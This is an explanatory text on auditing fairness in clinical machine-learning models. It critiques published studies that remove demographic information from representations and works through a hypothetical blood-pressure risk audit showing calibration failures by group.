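Suppose 30 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women in intensive care are unstable, and the encoder reduces each patient to one label, "stable" or "unstable". Among 100 men, it labels 27 of the 30 unstable patients and 3 of the 70 stable patients "unstable". Among 100 women, it labels 18 of the 30 unstable patients and 12 of the 70 stable patients "unstable". Both groups have 30 "unstable" labels per 100 patients, so men and women would be perfectly mixed in a plot of the labels, and no classifier could predict sex from the label better than chance. But the encoder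 misses 10% of unstable men and 40% of unstable women.

Calibration depends on whether patients with the same $B$ have the same average outcome, $E[Y\mid B,S=s]$, in every group, and these averages can differ even when the probe score is low. The model may still be fair when the probe score is high, because the outcome network may ignore the demographic information or use it to correct a faulty measurement.

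### What to measure in each group

For a blood pressure forecast, a developer should report the average error as well as the RMSE, because the RMSE combines two kinds of error:

$$\text{RMSE}^2=(\text{average error})^2+\text{variance of the errors}.$$

If a group's forecasts have an RMSE of 6.0 mmHg and are 2 mmHg too high on average, correcting that bias would lower the RMSE only to 5.7. The bias matters much more near a cutoff. Suppose an alert sounds when the forecast is below 50 mmHg, and a patient's actual pressure will be 49. With normally distributed errors, the alert would miss this patient 43% of the time without the bias and 57% of the time with it.

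To check calibration, the developer sorts each group's forecasts into bands and compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each band. A single average per group isn't enough, because forecasts that are too high for some patients can cancel out forecasts that are too low for others.

The developer should also count missed high-risk cases in each group. Zhang and colleagues used GITO's forecasts to help predict which of 205 patients would need a breathing tube again within six hours of its removal. The forecasts raised recall, the share of patients needing the tube again that the model caught, from 0.506 to 0.719, and halved the calibration error from 0.335 to 0.169. The team reports both results only for the whole cohort, which is too small to divide by ethnicity. The published recall and accuracy imply that about 89 patients needed the tube again. The paper also gives a count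 of 67, which doesn't fit those figures. If 7.7% of the 89 were Black, as in the MIMIC-III sample, recall for Black patients would depend on about seven people. Catching five of them would give a recall of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.96.

Every result for a group needs an uncertainty interval. If the interval is too wide to rule out serious harm, the developer needs data from more patients in that group before claiming that the model is fair.

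Gaps between groups are not enough, because a gap can close when the better-off group gets worse. In this invented example, two new models reduce the gap equally:

| Model | Missed cases, group A | Missed cases, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| New model 1 | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| New model 2 | 19% | 21% | 2 points |

The first new model helps group B, while the second harms both groups, a pattern researchers call levelling down. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down when testing fairness methods on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. One method, which sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize their error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup defined by race and sex.

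Tomar also shows why a developer should compare any change with the variation between ordinary training runs. He counted how often a method that narrowed a race or sex gap also widened the gap between subgroups defined by both race and sex, or lowered accuracy in the worst-off subgroup. Separate cutoffs did this in 94.2% of cases, but rerunning ordinary training with a new random seed, which also changed the data sample, did it in 55.0%. A developer who saw only the 94.2% figure would blame the method for harm that often appears by chance.

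### GITO's test on other ethnic groups

Zhang and colleagues trained models on White patients only and tested them on Asian, African-descent and Latino patients. The table gives the RMSE in mmHg six hours ahead, for models with their original adversarial balancing and with sMMD:

| Test patients | Number | ACTIN, adversarial | ACTIN, sMMD | Causal Transformer, adversarial | Causal Transformer, sMMD |
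|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 119 | 6.30 | 5.61 | 10.89 | 10.78 |
| African descent | 383 | 6.55 | 6.00 | 11.64 | 11.66 |
| Latino | 143 | 6.49 | 5.79 | 11.09 | 11.12 |
| Pooled | – | 6.02 | 5.49 | 11.35 | 11.36 |

With ACTIN, sMMD lowered the error in all three groups. It made almost no difference to the Causal Transformer, whose pooled error rose from 11.35 to 11.36. The base model mattered far more than the balancing method, since the Causal Transformer's errors were nearly twice ACTIN's.

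The baselines use adversarial balancing, as in the Amsterdam test, so the comparison can't show that balancing with sMMD helps other ethnic groups. Most of the gain may come from removing the adversary, as it did in the tumour simulation. Testing ACTIN with no balancing on the same patients would show how much sMMD contributes.

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match its table, which is more reliable. The text gives a reduction of 10.95% for patients of African descent and 8.8% for Asian patients. In the table, the reduction is 8.4% for patients of African descent and 10.95% for Asian patients, and 8.8% is the pooled figure. This changes the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues write that the gains were largest in groups with higher initial errors, but patients of African descent had the highest initial error with ACTIN and the smallest reduction.

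The pooled ACTIN errors are also lower than the errors in each of the three groups, which is only possible if the pooled row includes other patients or comes from other training runs.

**Better transfer doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups.** With ACTIN, the difference in error between Asian patients and patients of African descent grew from 0.25 to 0.39 mmHg, even though forecasts improved for both groups. The published results also don't include these models' error on White patients outside the training data, so we can't tell how much worse the models are for the other groups, or whether sMMD narrowed that gap. The closest available figure is an error of 5.21 mmHg, for models trained and tested on the general MIMIC-III population.

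The plus-or-minus values in the published table show how results varied over ten training runs, not how much they might change with different patients. We can roughly estimate that second uncertainty if we assume that the standard deviation of patients' squared errors equals their mean. The 95% interval for ACTIN with sMMD would then be about 5.1 to 6.1 for Asian patients and 5.7 to 6.3 for patients of African descent, so the difference of 0.39 between the groups could easily be due to chance. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise than comparing different groups, so the improvement from sMMD is probably more reliable than the ranking of the groups.

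Dividing the groups by disease leaves even fewer patients. Zhang and colleagues report that sMMD reduced error by 19.2% in Latino patients with cardiovascular disease. The cardiovascular test group has 75 patients across all three ethnic groups. If the share of Latino patients is the same there as in the three ethnic groups overall, the result depends on about 17 people.

A higher RMSE in one group might also mean that its patients' blood pressure is harder to predict. To check, a developer can compare the model with a simple forecast that repeats each patient's last measured pressure.

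Lu and Xu (2026) use a more informative design in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*. They predict which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, training on each of four racial groups in turn and testing on the other three. If a group still has high errors when the model trains on its own patients, poor transfer can't be the whole explanation. However, the dataset has 76,099 White records and only 641 Asian ones, so the training groups differ in size as well as race. A developer should repeat the comparison with equal numbers of records from each group.

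The method generates extra training records and trains the model to rely more on stable predictors. On average, it raised AUROC by about 2 percentage points over competing methods and cut the equalized-odds gap by more than 25%. The average gap can shrink even if results for one group get worse, so a hospital would also need the absolute results for each group.

### What happened when developers removed demographic information directly

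Unlike GITO, the methods in five medical imaging studies target demographic information directly:

- Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, split an encoder's output into a disease part and a demographic part, then penalize correlation between the two. They also pull together patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar images.
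- Njih, Fodjo and colleagues (2026), in *MIFR*, classify skin disease. Their encoder learns to make a second network uncertain about skin type, and to give similar vectors to two kinds of photograph of the same lesion.
- Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, start from the finished representations of an existing model for CT scans. They pass these through an autoencoder while an adversary tries to predict age and sex.
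- Tohyama, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, apply gradient reversal against sex and race to 7,169 heart ultrasound examinations.
- Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), in *FairREAD*, remove information about age, sex and race from chest X-ray representations, then add the patient's recorded attributes back.

The table compares each method with a version that does not try to remove demographic information:

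| Study | Probe result | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Accuracy for sex 86.2% → 82.5%, ethnicity 62.0% → 59.4%, age 72.3% → 69.4% | AUROC 0.838 → 0.834 | Equalized-odds gap 15.4 → 10.9 points |
| Njih and colleagues, same source as training | No probe; t-SNE only | Accuracy 93.1% → 93.3% | Accuracy gap 6.9 → 5.4 points; fairness ratio 0.67 → 0.87 |
| Njih and colleagues, external data | No probe | Accuracy 75.3% → 85.1% | Accuracy gap 20.7 → 14.1 points; fairness ratio 0.61 → 0.54 |
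| Zheng and colleagues | AUROC for sex 0.999 → 0.669; age error 2.7 → 4.2 years | Accuracy for cancer within a year 98.6% → 98.6% | Gap in detected cancers narrowed for sex and age |
| Tohyama and colleagues | Race: no clear change; sex: harder to predict only with stronger penalties | Large losses with strong penalties | No detectable narrowing of racial gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | No probe; t-SNE only | AUROC 0.819 → 0.839 | Equalized-odds gap 16.8 → 12.9 points |

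The X-ray study by Sun and colleagues has the clearest evidence of improved fairness, with 34,809 test images and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. But the improvement can't come from completely removing demographic information, because a new classifier could still identify sex 82.5% of the time. The researchers also measured how closely distances between patients in the disease representation matched those in a demographic one. This similarity fell by 59%, but that figure alone doesn't show that most demographic information was removed.

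The results don't show which groups benefited. Balanced accuracy, which counts sick and healthy patients equally, fell from 76.4% to 75.5%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because performance worsened for the group that had been doing better. Only the absolute results for each group would show whether this happened.

Zheng and colleagues removed much more information about sex, but an AUROC of 0.669 is still well above guessing. They used only linear probes and didn't test race. The unchanged accuracy for lung cancer is weak evidence that the model still works, because a model that never predicts cancer would be 98.6% accurate if 1.4% of scans came from patients who developed it. The researchers also report that AUROC for lung cancer rose slightly, which is better evidence.

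They then tested whether hiding sex protects a model from corrupted training data. When they flipped the cancer labels of male patients, the gap in cancer detection rates between the sexes rose to nearly 1 with the original representations, but never exceeded 0.046 with the adjusted ones. The small gap could mean that the model still detected cancers in both sexes, or that the false labels made it miss cancers equally often in both because it could no longer separate patients with reliable labels from the rest. The detection rates for each sex would show which happened.

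The ultrasound study provides the strongest evidence against assuming that an adversary will work. Tohyama and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, including zero, and trained new classifiers on the finished representations. The weakest penalty left sex and race about as predictable as before. Stronger penalties made sex somewhat harder to predict but substantially reduced diagnostic performance across 21 tasks, and race never became clearly harder to predict. Diagnostic performance differed between racial groups at the start, and a statistical test found no sign that the method changed those differences (p = 0.622). This result doesn't prove that the differences stayed the same, but it gives a hospital no reason to expect the method to reduce them.

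In the skin disease study, Njih and colleagues treat a t-SNE plot with well-mixed skin types as confirmation of fairness, but their accuracy figures are mixed. On external data, the accuracy gap between skin types narrowed, while the fairness ratio (the lowest accuracy divided by the highest) got worse. If both measures used the same group accuracies, a gap of 20.7 points and a ratio of 0.61 would mean that the highest accuracy was about 53%. But overall accuracy was 75.3%, so the two measures must use different accuracies. A table of accuracy by skin type would be easier to interpret than either measure.

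The study also suggests that hiding skin type wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Adding only the skin-type losses left the fairness ratio at 0.67 on the original data. Adding only the loss that matches the two kinds of photograph raised it to 0.87 and narrowed the accuracy gap to 3.9 points, less than the full model's 5.4. The version with the smallest gap, 2.7 points, was 90.4% accurate overall, compared with 93.1% for ordinary training, so its gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for some patients.

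### Why put demographic information back?

FairREAD is based on the assumption that demographic information can be useful for diagnosis but that an image encoder may use it in misleading ways. It first trains the encoder to hide age, sex and race. A separate network then uses the recorded attributes to rescale the image representation before the model makes a diagnosis.

Across four diseases, ordinary training had an average AUROC of 0.819. FCRO, an earlier method that removes demographic information without putting any back, averaged 0.788, while FairREAD averaged 0.839. FCRO's largest drop was for pneumonia, where ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.778, FCRO 0.715, and FairREAD 0.804.

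These results imply that some of the removed information helped predict disease. They don't show that removing it and putting it back is better than adding age, sex and race to an ordinary model, because Gao and colleagues didn't make that comparison. Their ordinary model received only the image, so FairREAD's advantage may come from the extra inputs.

The predictive value of demographic information also depends on the population. Gao and colleagues selected their X-rays to exaggerate differences in disease rates between groups, to about 16 percentage points for two diseases and 10 for the others, which makes demographics more useful for prediction. On X-rays from another hospital, removing demographic information with FCRO did not reduce accuracy. AUROC was slightly higher than with ordinary training for both diseases tested (0.798 against 0.787 for an enlarged heart, and 0.905 against 0.904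 for fluid around the lungs).

The choice of cutoff had a larger effect on fairness than the choice of model. Gao and colleagues gave each group its own cutoff, for FairREAD and for every method they compared it with. With their preferred cutoff rule, the equalized-odds gap was 12.9 points for FairREAD and 16.8 for ordinary training. The same FairREAD model had a gap of 37.7 points with the default cutoff of 0.5.

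This may help explain why Sun and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested FairREAD. In their test, it had a gap of 19.4 points, compared with 15.4 for ordinary training, and a lower AUROC. They also used a partly different set of diseases. A hospital should therefore test FairREAD on its own patients, with its own cutoffs, before assuming that it improves fairness.

A similar design for a model like GITO would keep age and sex out of the representation and pass them directly to the outcome network. Doctors could then see how much each attribute changes a forecast. The developer would still have to check the results for each group.

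### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts the risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Patients with a predicted risk above 15% get closer monitoring. The developer has matched the representations of two ethnic groups, A and B, and claims that the model is fair because a t-SNE plot shows the two groups evenly mixed. A new classifier that predicts the group from the representations also has an AUROC of only 0.50.

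To keep the arithmetic simple, the model sorts patients into only two levels of risk. The hospital tests it on 2,000 patients from group A and 500 from group B, with these results (95% intervals in brackets):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the high level | 25% | 25% |
| Predicted risk, high / low level | 44% / 12% | 44% / 12% |
| Actual risk, high / low level | 40% / 10% | 60% / 20% |
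| Average predicted risk | 20% | 20% |
| Average actual risk | 17.5% (15.8 to 19.2) | 30% (26 to 34) |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Drops missed | 43% (38 to 48) | 50% (42 to 58) |

The model looks well calibrated when both groups are combined, with 44% of patients at the high level and 12% at the low level having a drop, exactly as predicted. AUROC is almost the same in each group because it measures only how well the model ranks patients within a group.

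Checking the groups separately shows that the model underestimates the average risk in group B by 10 percentage points. Based on the interval, chance is not a plausible explanation. Parikh and colleagues showed that matched representations force the average prediction to be the same in both groups, so better training couldn't fix this error.

The error changes patients' care. Group B has 375 patients at the low level, with a predicted risk of 12% and an actual risk of 20%. Under the hospital's rule, all of them should get closer monitoring, but none do, and 75 have a drop.

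The difference in missed drops is less certain, at 7 percentage points with an interval from −2 to 17. An audit that checked only missed drops might therefore have found no clear problem.

The developer could close that gap by ignoring one in eight alarms in group A. The hospital would then miss 50% of drops in each group, but it would miss 25 more than before in group A and catch no more in group B.

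The hospital then tests the same model trained without demographic matching. This model predicts the actual risk at each level in both groups. Everyone in group B now gets closer monitoring, including 300 more patients who won't have a drop. The gap in missed drops grows to 43 points, and the t-SNE plot shows two clearly separated groups. But group A's care is unchanged, and the hospital catches the 75 drops in group B that the matched model missed.
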